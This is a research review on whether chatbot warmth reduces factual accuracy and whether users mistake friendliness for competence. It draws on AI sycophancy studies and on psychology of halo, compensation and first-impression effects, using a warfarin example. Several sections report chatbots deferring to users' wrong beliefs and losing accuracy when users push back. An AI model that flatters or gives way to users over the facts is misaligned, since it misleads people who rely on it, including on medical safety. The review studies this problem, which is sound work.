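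A similar approach worked with instructions alone. Of the eight instructions Shi and colleagues tried, the one to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced the best score on TriviaQA. GPT-4o-mini answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly with a plain instruction and 62% with the warm instruction from the *Nature* study. Some of that drop may come from the marking, which required an exact match and could penalise a correct answer worded differently.

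In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) identified one pattern of a model's internal activity for warmth and another for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They then strengthened or weakened each pattern while the model ran. Weakening the sycophancy pattern cut the sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but it also cut the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. After they adjusted the patterns to overlap less, they could restore warmth to about 43 while keeping sycophancy near 51. This suggests that developers can partly separate the two, although most of the work used Llama 2, a model from 2023.

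### Newer models and disagreement with the user

All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024. Models released since then make fewer errors on questions like these, so warmth may add fewer errors. In the study's statistical model, warmth multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5. An error rate of 20% would then rise to about 28%, but one of 5% would rise only to about 7.5%.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the more recent GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. It scored 53% or 54% on neutral exam questions with each set. The results were very different when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

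| Instructions to the model | Accuracy after the user argued back |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 44.7% |
| Put agreement first, even over accuracy | 8.7% |

The bottom row mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The third row is closer to an ordinary friendly chatbot, but the instructions there also included agreeableness, and Naveed and Fain say that their design cannot separate the effects of agreement and warmth. Still, the pattern resembles the *Nature* result for false beliefs. A supportive chatbot may answer open questions as accurately as any other chatbot but be less accurate when the user has already said what she thinks. The user on warfarin would run a greater risk if she asked "Ibuprofen is fine, isn't it?" than if she asked which painkillers were safe.

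Even the direction of the link between friendliness and deference varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions more often. The other four did not show this link, and in one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, the correlation was −.48. Because the prompts asked about opinions, the study measures deference more than factual accuracy. Still, a user cannot tell from a friendly reply alone which kind of model wrote it.

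### What the tone cannot tell a user

These experiments compared versions of the same model, but users choose between different products, and differences between products can easily outweigh the effect of tone. In the earlier version of the *Nature* paper, the warm GPT-4o answered 88% of plain questions correctly, more than any of the other four models in its original form. A user who chose the bluntest chatbot on the list could have ended up with a much less accurate one. To measure how well warmth predicts accuracy across the market, researchers would need to rate both in many chatbots that people use.

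The *Nature* study also tested models without users. It shows that a warm chatbot can be wrong more often, but it did not measure whether people believe a warm chatbot more. Measuring that requires experiments with users.

The two problems could combine. Suppose, for example, that a neutral chatbot is right 80% of the time and its warm version has the average accuracy penalty of 7.43 points. A user who knows the neutral version's accuracy takes warmth as a sign of accuracy and guesses that the warm version is right 85% of the time. The extra five points are an illustrative assumption.

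| Version | Answers she believes are right | Answers that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Warm, with no loss of accuracy | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Warm, with the average penalty | 85% | 72.6% | 12.4 points |
| Warm, with the penalty for sadness | 85% | 68.1% | 16.9 points |

If the warm version were less accurate than the neutral one by the average of 7.4 points, a user who ignored tone would still overestimate its accuracy by that amount. To be well calibrated, she would have to trust it less than the neutral one.

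A friendly tone is too weak a signal to help a user judge a single answer. If a user saw equal numbers of answers from the two versions, the correlation between warmth and accuracy would be about −.09. The average thin-slice correlation was positive, at .39.

The gap also affects how many errors she accepts. If she picks answers to accept at random, and accepts the same share that she believes are right, she accepts 16 wrong answers per 100 from the neutral version and about 23 (85 × 0.2743) from the warm version with the average penalty. If she still accepted only 80% of the warm version's answers, she would accept about 22 wrong ones. In this example, most of the extra errors come from the warm version's lower accuracy, and only one or two come from her added trust.

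## How friendliness comes to be read as competence

A friendly tone is poor evidence that a chatbot is accurate, but users may treat it as evidence anyway. The user on warfarin has little else to judge by, so she may guess the chatbot's ability from its tone.

Psychologists have two opposite predictions about how competent a friendly chatbot will seem. The halo effect would make it seem more competent than a neutral one, while a pattern called compensation would make it seem less competent, much as patients might assume that the nicest doctor in a practice isn't the sharpest. Experiments on how people judge one another have found both patterns.

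### One word in a list of seven

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read students a list of traits and asked them to imagine the person who had them. One group of 90 heard that the person was intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another group of 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". The students wrote a short sketch of the person, then chose the trait from each pair of opposites that better fit their impression.

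That one word changed much of the impression. In the warm group 91% called the person generous, against 8% in the cold group. The warm person also seemed happier, funnier and more popular. But the two groups gave similar answers about whether the person was reliable, honest, serious and strong. Asch took this as evidence against a simple halo effect, which would have pushed every judgement in the same direction.

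Reliability and honesty are close to what a user wants from a source of medical facts, so the result gives little reason to expect that a kind chatbot will seem more dependable. It is less informative about ability, because both lists already described the person as intelligent and skillful. On the item closest to ability, a choice between "wise" and "shrewd", the warm group leaned towards wise and the cold group towards shrewd. The two groups imagined different kinds of intelligence, and most people would rather take advice from someone wise than from someone shrewd.

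Warmth did not always help. When Asch put "warm" in a list with "vain", "shrewd" and "unscrupulous", most students thought the warmth was fake. One wrote that the person "was warm only when it worked in with his scheme". A user who thinks of a chatbot as a company's sales tool might also think its sympathy is fake.

In a replication of *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Nauts and colleagues (2014) gave Asch's trait lists to 1,023 people online. Replacing "warm" with "cold" again made their descriptions of the person less favourable. Replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no measurable difference, although Asch had found a modest one. Much of a chatbot's friendliness, such as thanking the user or offering more help, is closer to politeness than to warmth. These results suggest that such courtesies may do little to improve users' impressions of the chatbot.

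Nauts and colleagues also asked people to rank the traits by how much each had shaped their impression. Of those who saw the warm list, 55% ranked "intelligent" first and 20% "warm". When people have direct information about ability, they seem to give it at least as much weight as warmth.

### A substitute teacher

Asch's students never met the person they described. Kelley tested the same two words with a real person in *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions of Persons* (1950). He told 55 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that their usual instructor was away and gave each of them a note about the substitute. The notes were identical except that some described him as "very warm" and the rest as "rather cold". The substitute then led a 20-minute discussion with both groups in the same room.

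| Quality | Average rating, "very warm" note | Average rating, "rather cold" note | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 5.6 | 10.4 | Yes |
| Considerate | 6.3 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Humorous | 8.3 | 11.7 | Yes |
| Knows his stuff | 3.5 | 4.6 | No |
| Intelligent | 4.8 | 5.1 | No |

*Lower numbers mean more of the quality*

The note had large effects on ratings of warmth-related qualities and small, uncertain effects on ratings of ability. Kelley allowed that a halo might have influenced the ratings of intelligence, but less than it influenced those of considerateness. The experiment had only 27 students in one group and 28 in the other, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The gap on "knows his stuff" is in the direction a halo would produce.

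The instructor's behaviour also limited the note's effect. Two men took turns as the substitute, and students found one of them humourless whichever note they had read.

The note may have affected the students' behaviour too. Of those who expected a warm instructor, 56% joined the discussion, compared with 32% of the others, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If a curt chatbot discourages questions in the same way, its users will see fewer answers that could improve their opinion of it.

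### The Belgian instructor and his accent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguished a weak form of the halo from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone assume that the qualities they know little about are good too. In the strong form, liking changes how people judge even the qualities they can observe.

To test the strong form, they filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. He was warm and respectful of his students in one interview and cold and rigid in the other, where he said he gave weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview. On an eight-point scale, their liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

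Most students who saw the warm interview found the instructor's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating. He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two films.

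The students did not notice the influence. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said these features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of the features. Nisbett and Wilson concede that these students may have been partly right if his looks and accent really were unattractive, but in that case the students who saw the warm interview were wrong to think the features had made no difference.

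Chatbot users may also misjudge why they trust or distrust a chatbot. Someone put off by a curt chatbot could sincerely blame the quality of its answers, so researchers learn more by varying the chatbot's tone than by asking users whether it affected them.

These ratings covered the instructor's personal attributes, but not whether his statements were true or whether he knew his subject. Liking someone may affect judgements of taste, such as how pleasant an accent is, more easily than judgements of fact. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) whose task was closer to judging an answer. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it than when they thought an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. Looks are a different cue from kindness, but an irrelevant impression still affected the students'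 marks even though they could read the essay for themselves.

The weak form of the halo effect is enough to mislead a user who cannot judge an answer about warfarin, because her liking for the chatbot does not have to outweigh any evidence she can recognize.

### When warmth makes people seem less able

In the stereotype content model, developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, warmth and competence are separate dimensions of how people see social groups, so a group can be high on one and low on the other. In *Competence and warmth in context* (Kervyn, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2008), for example, Belgian students rated Italy as warmer but less competent than Germany.

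The compensation effect is the further claim that people trade warmth and competence off against each other when they compare. Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, gave participants lists of things that members of two invented groups had done. Participants judged a group to be colder when the lists made it look more able than the other, and less able when the lists made it look warmer.

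The pattern reversed when each participant read about only one group. The able group then received higher warmth ratings than the less able one, which is a halo effect. Judd and colleagues concluded that compensation occurs only when people compare groups.

The comparison also has to involve a clear difference. *Compensation is for real* reports compensation when the gap between two groups was large, but when it was smaller, people favoured their own group. According to *Compensation between warmth and competence* (Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd, 2010), the trade-off is specific to warmth and competence.

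The second experiment by Kervyn, Yzerbyt and colleagues only partly supports compensation. They asked 79 students to rate Canada, either alone or after rating Japan or Brazil. Canada's competence averaged 5.58 out of 7 when students rated it alone and 4.94 after they rated Japan, which they considered highly competent. Compensation should also have made Canada seem warmer after Japan and more competent after Brazil, but neither happened. The one clear shift could be an ordinary contrast effect, with Canada looking less competent next to a very competent country.

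Later work found that compensation can appear without an explicit comparison. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) described one man to 80 students using five traits. One trait was always "industrious", and the other four were either all warm or all cold. On a nine-point scale, students rated the cold man's competence at 6.70 and the warm man's at 6.13. The researchers suggest that an unusually cold person makes people think of everyone who is nicer, so they compare without being asked to.

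They also describe a related "innuendo effect", in which someone introduced only as "very nice, sociable, and outgoing" seems less able than someone described in generally positive terms, because listeners take the failure to mention ability as a sign that it is lacking.

| Situation | Typical result |
|---|---|
| People judge one group, with little information on one dimension | Halo |
| People compare two groups that clearly differ | Compensation |
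| People read about one person, with four words on warmth and one on ability | Compensation |
| People watch one person for 20 minutes after reading a note about his warmth | Little or no effect on rated ability |

Someone who uses only one chatbot is closest to the first row, so a friendly chat might make that chatbot seem more competent. Someone who puts the same question to a chatty assistant and a terse one is closer to the second row, and might decide the terse one is the expert.

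### What people's ratings of chatbots show

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* tested the two predictions on AI more directly than the earlier research could. Its 115 participants had more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was told to be. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

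Each quality had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level, and every participant tried all nine combinations of the two qualities in their condition. They rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Rated warmth | Rated competence | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +2.31 | +3.02 |
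| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The first row shows a small halo effect. Instructions that made the chatbot seem 2.83 points warmer made it seem only 0.40 points more competent, or about 0.14 points for each point of warmth. Perceived competence had about twice as strong an effect on perceived warmth, at 0.29 points for each point of competence.

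Participants judged the warmer versions more competent, even though each person used warm and cold versions in turn, which gave compensation a fair chance to appear. Warmth had a similar effect on trust whether or not the chatbot was capable. Coldness did not make a capable chatbot more trusted, as the "industrious" experiment might suggest it would. But participants rated one version at a time, and compensation might still appear when people choose directly between two chatbots.

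The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of warmth's effect on trust came through perceived competence. The competence instructions raised trust by about 0.78 points for each point they added to rated competence (2.31 ÷ 2.97). At the same rate, the 0.40 points that warmth added to rated competence would account for about 0.31 points of trust, or roughly half of warmth's total effect of 0.60. This estimate is probably too high, because the competence instructions also made the chatbot seem warmer, which may have produced some of the added trust.

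Almost all of the benefit came from avoiding coldness. Moving from minimal to medium warmth raised rated competence by 0.44 points and trust by 0.54. Moving from medium to maximal warmth made no clear difference to either. An ordinary chatbot is already fairly polite, so making it friendlier may add very little. Experiments that compare a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one can overstate the effect of a friendly opening, because much of the gap may come from people reacting badly to rudeness.

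### Sympathy and understanding

Affective empathy made the chatbot seem 1.31 points warmer but no more competent, trustworthy or useful. A general halo effect should have raised those ratings too. Cognitive empathy had little effect on perceived warmth but clearly raised perceived competence. On this evidence, a chatbot that responds to news of a bad week with "I'm so sad to hear that" may seem kinder but no better informed. If it replies "It sounds as if the deadline is worrying you more than the workload", it may seem more able because it has shown that it understood the user.

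This may explain part of the small halo effect in the first row. The warmth instructions also raised ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy by 1.33 points, so participants may have been responding to how well it seemed to understand them rather than to its friendliness.

However, the instructions did not fully separate the two kinds of empathy. Instructions for more cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, while instructions for more affective empathy raised those same ratings by 0.46. The cognitive instructions may have changed something else that participants noticed, such as how closely the replies dealt with their questions.

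Two experiments in which people judged a chatbot without using it found no effect of warmth on how competent it seemed. Plagge and Jucks, in *Just Like a Human?* (2025), adapted Asch's method for 307 university students in Germany, who read about a chatbot that gave academic advice. Students whose description called it friendly, empathetic and warm rated it as warmer and more benevolent. But of Asch's seven adjectives, which included "intelligent" and "skillful", only "warm" was rated significantly higher, by 0.93 points out of 7.

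The descriptions presented the chatbot as accurate whether or not they called it kind, so warmth could do little to suggest ability, as in Asch's experiment. A third of the students also did not correctly remember whether the description had included kindness.

In the second of these experiments, *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages* (2024), 168 people judged chatbots from short written messages. Sociable cues made the chatbots seem warmer but had no effect on ratings of competence or trust. Compensation would have lowered competence ratings in both experiments, but no drop was reported in either.

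### Personal and factual topics

The halo effect might be stronger when people discuss their own lives, because a factual conversation gives them more reason to think about whether the chatbot is right. In the Gemini experiment, the researchers assigned each participant one of four topics. They classed relationship advice and healthy living as personal, and biology and nineteenth-century American history as factual.

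In the part of the experiment that varied warmth and competence, participants with personal topics rated the chatbot as warmer and more human-like (4.09 points against 3.32) than participants with factual topics did, and felt closer to it (2.51 against 1.68). But they did not rate it as more competent, useful or trustworthy. The same was true in the part that varied empathy. According to the paper's abstract, personal topics amplify the effects of warmth and empathy, but the amplification it reports concerns human-likeness and connection.

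The study is too small to rule out a modest difference. Each participant had only one topic, so the comparison for warmth and competence involves 58 people divided between two kinds of topic. The researchers found, however, that topic and its interactions with warmth and competence explained little of the variation in ratings.

For both kinds of topic, then, the ratings fit a small halo better than compensation when people judge one chatbot at a time. These ratings measure what people think of the chatbot and may not predict whether they follow its advice. The warfarin conversation also moves from a personal topic to a factual one, whereas participants in the Gemini experiment stayed on one topic throughout. Their ratings therefore cannot show whether warmth in a personal conversation makes a chatbot seem more competent when the subject turns to drugs.

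## How long a first impression lasts among people

Job interviews also move from friendly talk to questions with better and worse answers. The interviewer and the candidate usually chat for a few minutes about the traffic or the weather. In a structured interview, the interviewer then asks every candidate the same questions and scores each answer on the same scale. Researchers can compare those scores with the interviewer's first impression to see whether the impression affects the scores, and for how long.

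### The interviewer who skipped the small talk

Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010), in *Initial evaluations in the interview*, compared interviewers' opinions of candidates during the small talk with the interviewers' later ratings and with internship offers. The early opinions correlated at .42 with the ratings and .22 with the offers, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings and 5% in offers.

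The correlation of .42 has two possible explanations. Candidates who chat well may also answer well, in which case they deserve their high scores. Or a pleasant chat may make the same answers sound better. To help distinguish these, the researchers separated how competent a candidate seemed during the small talk from how much the interviewer liked the candidate and felt similar to them. They then tested how much better they could predict later judgements by adding the early judgement of competence to liking and similarity.

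| Who made the later judgement | Extra variation explained by the early judgement of competence |
|---|---|
| The same interviewer | 5% |
| A separate interviewer | 5% |
| Another interviewer, who skipped the small talk | 5% |

The last row is the most informative. The first interviewer's opinion of a candidate's competence predicted the judgement of another interviewer, who had not been part of that conversation, about as well as it predicted the first interviewer's own. It would not have done so if it had only been the after-effect of a pleasant conversation. The first interviewer had evidently noticed something about the candidate that showed again in a different interview.

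The comparison shows that the link does not depend on one interviewer's impression lasting. But two interviewers can share a prejudice, so both may have responded to something other than ability, such as a confident voice that has nothing to do with the job.

An interviewer's liking for a candidate and similarity to the candidate did not significantly predict other interviewers' judgements. If liking a candidate raises an interviewer's scores, the increase probably reflects little that another interviewer would confirm. This is a bad sign for users of friendly chatbots, because a friendly opening is more likely to make users like the chatbot than to show them what it can do.

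### What interviewers notice first

*Candidate characteristics driving initial impressions during rapport building* (Barrick, Dustin and colleagues, 2012) examined what shapes the early impression. According to *Interview decisions are influenced by initial rapport* (2011), a summary of the research, each student volunteer had two interviews with different business professionals. The volunteers also took personality tests and talked with a series of peers, who rated how articulate the volunteers were.

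Among 130 job candidates, outgoing and well-spoken people made better early impressions, even after Barrick and colleagues adjusted for job qualifications. Being outgoing and well-spoken also raised the scores for candidates' answers to the structured interview questions, mainly through the impression formed before those questions began.

Part of this influence is fair, since speaking well is useful in many jobs and being outgoing is useful in some. But *Don't Be Blinded by Charm . . . a Caution on Hiring* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016) points out that an outgoing candidate may get higher marks in all areas than an equally qualified but reserved one. Fluency is also a better sign of ability in a person than in a chatbot, since most current chatbots write fluently even when their facts are wrong.

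### Twelve questions in the same order

In *Initial Impressions*, Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016) tracked the effect of small talk from answer to answer in 163 mock interviews. Shaffer describes the set-up in *Scheller Professor Offers Advice for Successful Job Interviews*. The interviewers were 54 graduate students in human resources, and the candidates were undergraduates with real job interviews a week later. Each pair talked for two or three minutes about topics unrelated to the job before the interviewer asked 12 job-related questions.

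The interviewers recorded their first impressions right after the small talk. A separate group of raters watched videos of the question period only, so the small talk could not affect their scores. This let the researchers divide the influence of the first impression into two parts (Fradera, 2016, *Psychologists have looked into the importance of the pre-interview chitchat*).

The interviewers' first impressions correlated with the scores from the video raters, who had never seen the small talk, so the small talk had given the interviewers some useful information about how well candidates would answer.

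The other part looks like carry-over. The first impression partly explained why interviewers and video raters scored the same answers differently. Candidates who had made a good impression tended to get higher scores from the interviewer than from the video raters. The video raters also scored each candidate's appearance, voice and body language. Swider reports in *Recruitment* that the first impression still predicted interviewers' scores after the researchers accounted for these ratings.

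This second part faded during the interview. Swider reports that first impressions were significantly related to the score for the first question, and that the link weakened on average with each later question. In HCAMag's *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds*, Swider says the link was strong for the first handful of questions, but the first impression was "basically unrelated" to the last handful.

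The interviewers may have relied less on the small talk as they heard more answers. However, every candidate got the same 12 questions in the same order, so the later questions may have been ones where a first impression matters less. Shuffling the questions would distinguish between the two explanations.

Even an effect that fades can change a decision. Suppose a good first impression adds 0.6 points to the score for the first answer, 0.5 to the second, and so on down to nothing for the seventh. It then adds an average of 0.5 points over the first three answers, but only about 0.18 over 12. Swider told HCAMag that the early boost was enough to move some borderline candidates into the top 20%, who would get a second interview. The user on warfarin asks her chatbot one question about ibuprofen right after the friendly chat, when the effect of a first impression should be strongest.

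### The same applicant for everyone

The candidates in those interviews differed in real ability, and even careful comparison raters cannot fully correct for those differences. In *Liar at First Sight?*, 247 mock interviewers judged the same applicant after receiving different information about how the applicant's qualifications ranked.

Interviewers who had seen a poorer ranking thought the applicant performed worse. They also found the applicant less competent, less likeable and more conceited, and suspected more faking. Since the applicant was the same, these differences came from the ranking. This is clear evidence that early information affects how people later judge someone, and can affect how honest that person seems.

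The researchers also varied how hard the applicant tried to make a good impression early in the interview, but this had no consistent effect on interviewers' first impressions or later judgements. Attempts to impress an interviewer can include boasting as well as friendliness, so the experiment did not test warmth alone. Still, early information about ability affected later judgements more reliably than early charm did. A chatbot that introduces itself as a medical specialist might therefore gain more trust than one that asks about the user's week.

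Other studies of job selection also suggest that early impressions carry information as well as bias. Ingold, Dönni and Lievens (2018), in *A Dual-Process Theory Perspective to Better Understand Judgments in Assessment Centers*, studied 100 people who practised for job applications with group discussions and presentations. Trained assessors rated their performance, and other raters gave first impressions from two-minute clips. The two sets of ratings partly agreed. The first impressions seemed to reflect how conscientious and emotionally stable people appeared, with little sign of bias from looks or liking. As in the thin-slice studies of teachers, the people who watched the clips did not make the later ratings, so carry-over cannot explain the agreement.

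### After a month

*First Impressions at Work*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 204 samples from 145 studies, seems to contradict the rapid fading in the 12-question interviews. It found that first impressions still predicted how people judged one another, and what happened to them at work, more than a month later. HCAMag reports that an impression from the first few minutes correlated at .51 with the same impression at least a month later. It also reports that the correlation between first impressions and outcomes such as hiring and job performance fell from about .5 to about .3 after a month. The share of variation in those outcomes that first impressions explained therefore fell from about 25% to about 9%.

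As with the teachers' end-of-term ratings, the correlation of .51 could come from people behaving consistently rather than from a lasting impression. The University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) acknowledges the meta-analysis cannot show that first impressions cause later outcomes.

The two sets of results also concern different judgements. The interviewers scored specific answers on a fixed scale, while much of the meta-analysis concerns overall opinions of a person. According to HCAMag, first impressions were most strongly linked to relational outcomes, such as whether a manager wanted to mentor or trust someone. The link was slightly weaker for performance ratings and promotions, which usually involve a structured or documented review.

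A user could therefore keep a high opinion of a friendly chatbot for weeks even if that opinion had stopped affecting how she judged its answers. A trust questionnaire would then show a lasting effect that was absent from her decisions. But most users do not score answers on a scale as interviewers do. If she accepts an answer because she trusts the chatbot in general, her first impression may affect her decisions for longer.

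### Why one lie outweighs one kindness

Later evidence changes an impression much more when it is diagnostic, meaning that one kind of person is much more likely to produce it than another. Suppose 90% of honest people and 60% of dishonest people would help a stranger with a heavy bag. Helping is only 1.5 times as likely from an honest person, so it is weak evidence of honesty. If 15% of dishonest people and 1% of honest people would fake an expense claim, a fake claim is 15 times as likely from a dishonest person. With these figures, it would take about seven separate acts of help to outweigh one fake claim.

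Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, found that people give more weight to behaviour they see as rare. Bad acts reveal more about morality than good ones do, because dishonest people often behave well but few people behave very badly. For ability, successes reveal more than failures, because skilled people sometimes fail but unskilled people seldom do something brilliant. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* cites an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider in which a single dishonest act led most people to describe the person as dishonest.

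The evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* tested for it in both traits and found little sign of it. Researchers often treat both friendliness and honesty as warmth, but the two may affect impressions differently. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* cites evidence that moral information changes impressions more than information about sociability or competence. A chatbot's small talk is mostly evidence of sociability, so evidence of dishonesty could easily outweigh it.

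### One new fact about Bob

*A Process Dissociation Model of Implicit Rapid Revision* (Cone and Calanchini, 2021) describes earlier research in which participants learned 100 things about a stranger named Bob, all of which made him seem like a good person. They then read that he had recently mutilated a small animal. The researchers measured participants' implicit evaluations of Bob, which are inferred from the speed or accuracy of responses rather than from stated opinions. The one new fact turned these evaluations from positive to negative.

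The effect is not always so complete. In their first experiment, Cone and Calanchini gave 350 people a positive impression of Bob, then told some of them that he had been convicted of a serious crime and the others that he had bought a soda. On a scale where zero is neutral, implicit evaluations averaged 0.16 among those told of the conviction and 0.53 among the others. News of the conviction removed most, but not all, of the good impression.

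The review *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated* concludes that these impressions can change quickly when new information reveals a lot about the person, is believable or changes how earlier events are understood. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* reports that revised impressions can last for weeks or months.

When someone corrects a chatbot, the believability of the correction could matter a great deal. The user on warfarin might change her mind at once if her pharmacist told her ibuprofen was dangerous for her, but not if she read the same warning in an anonymous comment online.

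### When later evidence contradicts a good start

*Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* (Li, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2026) used less extreme facts than Bob's crimes, such as an employee refusing to help at work. In the second experiment, 97 people with management experience read three new facts a day about an invented employee and three about a holiday home, for six days. One started well, with only good facts for two days, and then got steadily worse, while the other started badly and improved. Over the six days, participants read nine good and nine bad facts about each.

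Participants gave extra weight to facts that contradicted their first impression, especially after a good start. The researchers had expected them to favour facts that fitted it. On the average estimate, one bad fact about an employee who had started well counted about as much as four good ones. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the employee and the holiday home, so it may not depend on judging a person.

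These results seriously challenge the idea that a good start protects someone from later criticism, but they may not apply fully to a chatbot conversation. Participants learned the facts over several days, and Li and colleagues suggest that people may defend their first opinions more over shorter periods. The employee's failings were also mostly moral, such as being unkind to colleagues, whereas a wrong answer about a drug is more like a failure of ability. The researchers had planned to test only for confirmation bias and developed their models after seeing the results of the first experiment, although the second experiment found the same pattern.

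### Clear and unclear evidence

Contradictory evidence can change an impression only if people recognise it as contradictory. They tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour in line with what is already on their minds. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 1977 experiment in which people judged the same behaviour differently depending on whether they had first been thinking of the trait "bold" or "reckless".

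In *What are my friends really like?*, Silver, Yu and colleagues asked 142 people, in groups of friends, to rate one another before and after a virtual escape room, an online game in which a team solves puzzles together. The more someone had liked a friend beforehand, the more they raised their rating of that friend's sociability. Ratings of competence depended partly on how well the friend had performed.

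Even with clear results, people showed some bias, raising their competence ratings more for friends they had considered similar to themselves. Success is also unusually easy to see in a puzzle, since everyone on the team knows when someone has solved it.

Some qualities also take longer to observe than others. In an example from Kammrath, Ames and Scholer, a man who meets a new colleague at a company function might see many signs of how sociable she is within five minutes, but might need days or weeks to see as many signs of how conscientious she is. Likewise, a chatbot user has plenty of evidence of friendliness by the end of the first chat, but may have none about accuracy.

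### What this predicts for an adviser

The research on people suggests that a friendly opening should have its largest effect on the first answers, and that the effect should shrink as the user learns how good the adviser is. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the user's first impression counts for as much as four answers whose quality she can judge. After *n* such answers, its share of her opinion is:

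share of first impression = 4 / (4 + *n*)

The first impression makes up all of her opinion before the first answer, half of it after four answers, and a quarter after twelve. The figure of four is only an illustration, and some impressions will be much easier to change.

The important number, *n*, is how many answers a person can judge. An interviewer with a scoring guide can learn something from each of 12 answers. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions could ask a chatbot 12 questions about her medicines and still have no idea whether it was reliable. Her *n* stays near zero, and the effect of the friendly opening may hardly fade. A pharmacist who asked the same questions would soon have better evidence of the chatbot's reliability than its manner.

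The effect should also be larger for ambiguous answers. If the chatbot says ibuprofen is "usually fine for occasional use", a user with a favourable impression of the chatbot may take this as permission, while a suspicious user might notice the word "usually". Users have less room for interpretation if the chatbot gives a maximum dose that differs from the one on the box.

If people give extra weight to evidence that contradicts a good impression, a friendly chatbot could end up less trusted than a neutral one after the same clear error. But an error made from ignorance doesn't contradict an impression of kindness, so the user may still think the chatbot meant well. She is likely to react more strongly if she discovers that it invented a medical source, because that looks dishonest. *'If Immoral Then Unable'*, a series of four experiments with 1,418 people, found that immoral behaviour also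 made someone seem less able.

If these predictions are right, researchers who give participants 20 easily checked answers and measure trust only at the end may find no effect of a friendly opening, even if it strongly influenced trust in the first answer.

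## Experiments that varied how an interaction with an AI system began

Researchers have also tested first impressions of AI systems by varying people's first minutes with a chatbot, robot or other system. Some experiments varied how friendly the system was, and others varied how often it was right. Friendliness and correct answers can both leave a good impression, but only a record of correct answers is evidence of accuracy.

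### A chat about stress, then a moral dilemma

In the warfarin example, a personal chat leads to a question with serious consequences. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, used a similar sequence with 447 people from an online panel in China. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes the steps:

1. Each participant had a 20-turn conversation with a chatbot about personal stress and ways of coping, which took about six minutes. A warm version expressed care and used emojis. A competent version was formal, logical and efficient.
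2. The participant read a moral dilemma. In the low-severity version someone could come to harm but nobody could die. In the high-severity version lives were at risk.
3. The chatbot gave a pre-written answer, which either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause any harm.
4. The participant rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity, and how far it seemed able to make moral choices and feel moral concern.

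The effect of the chatbot's style depended on the stakes of the dilemma. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral concern. When lives were at risk, they saw more moral concern and more capacity for moral choice in the competent chatbot, particularly when it recommended accepting a smaller harm. Style alone had little effect on how participants perceived either moral quality. A general halo effect would have made the warm chatbot more trusted in every dilemma.

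The evidence for a reversal in trust itself is weaker. Dolan describes the high-stakes result in terms of moral choice and moral concern, and quotes Zhang's broader conclusion that trust depends on whether the chatbot's manner suits the situation. He gives no effect sizes. Each of the eight combinations of style, severity and kind of answer had about 56 people, so a result that appears mainly for one kind of answer at one level of severity comes from fairly small groups.

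Even if warmth does help less when the stakes are high, that probably wouldn't protect the user on warfarin. Participants in the experiment read a description of what was at stake, whereas she thinks she is asking about a headache. She would already have to know that the two drugs interact to recognize that she is at risk of serious, possibly fatal, bleeding.

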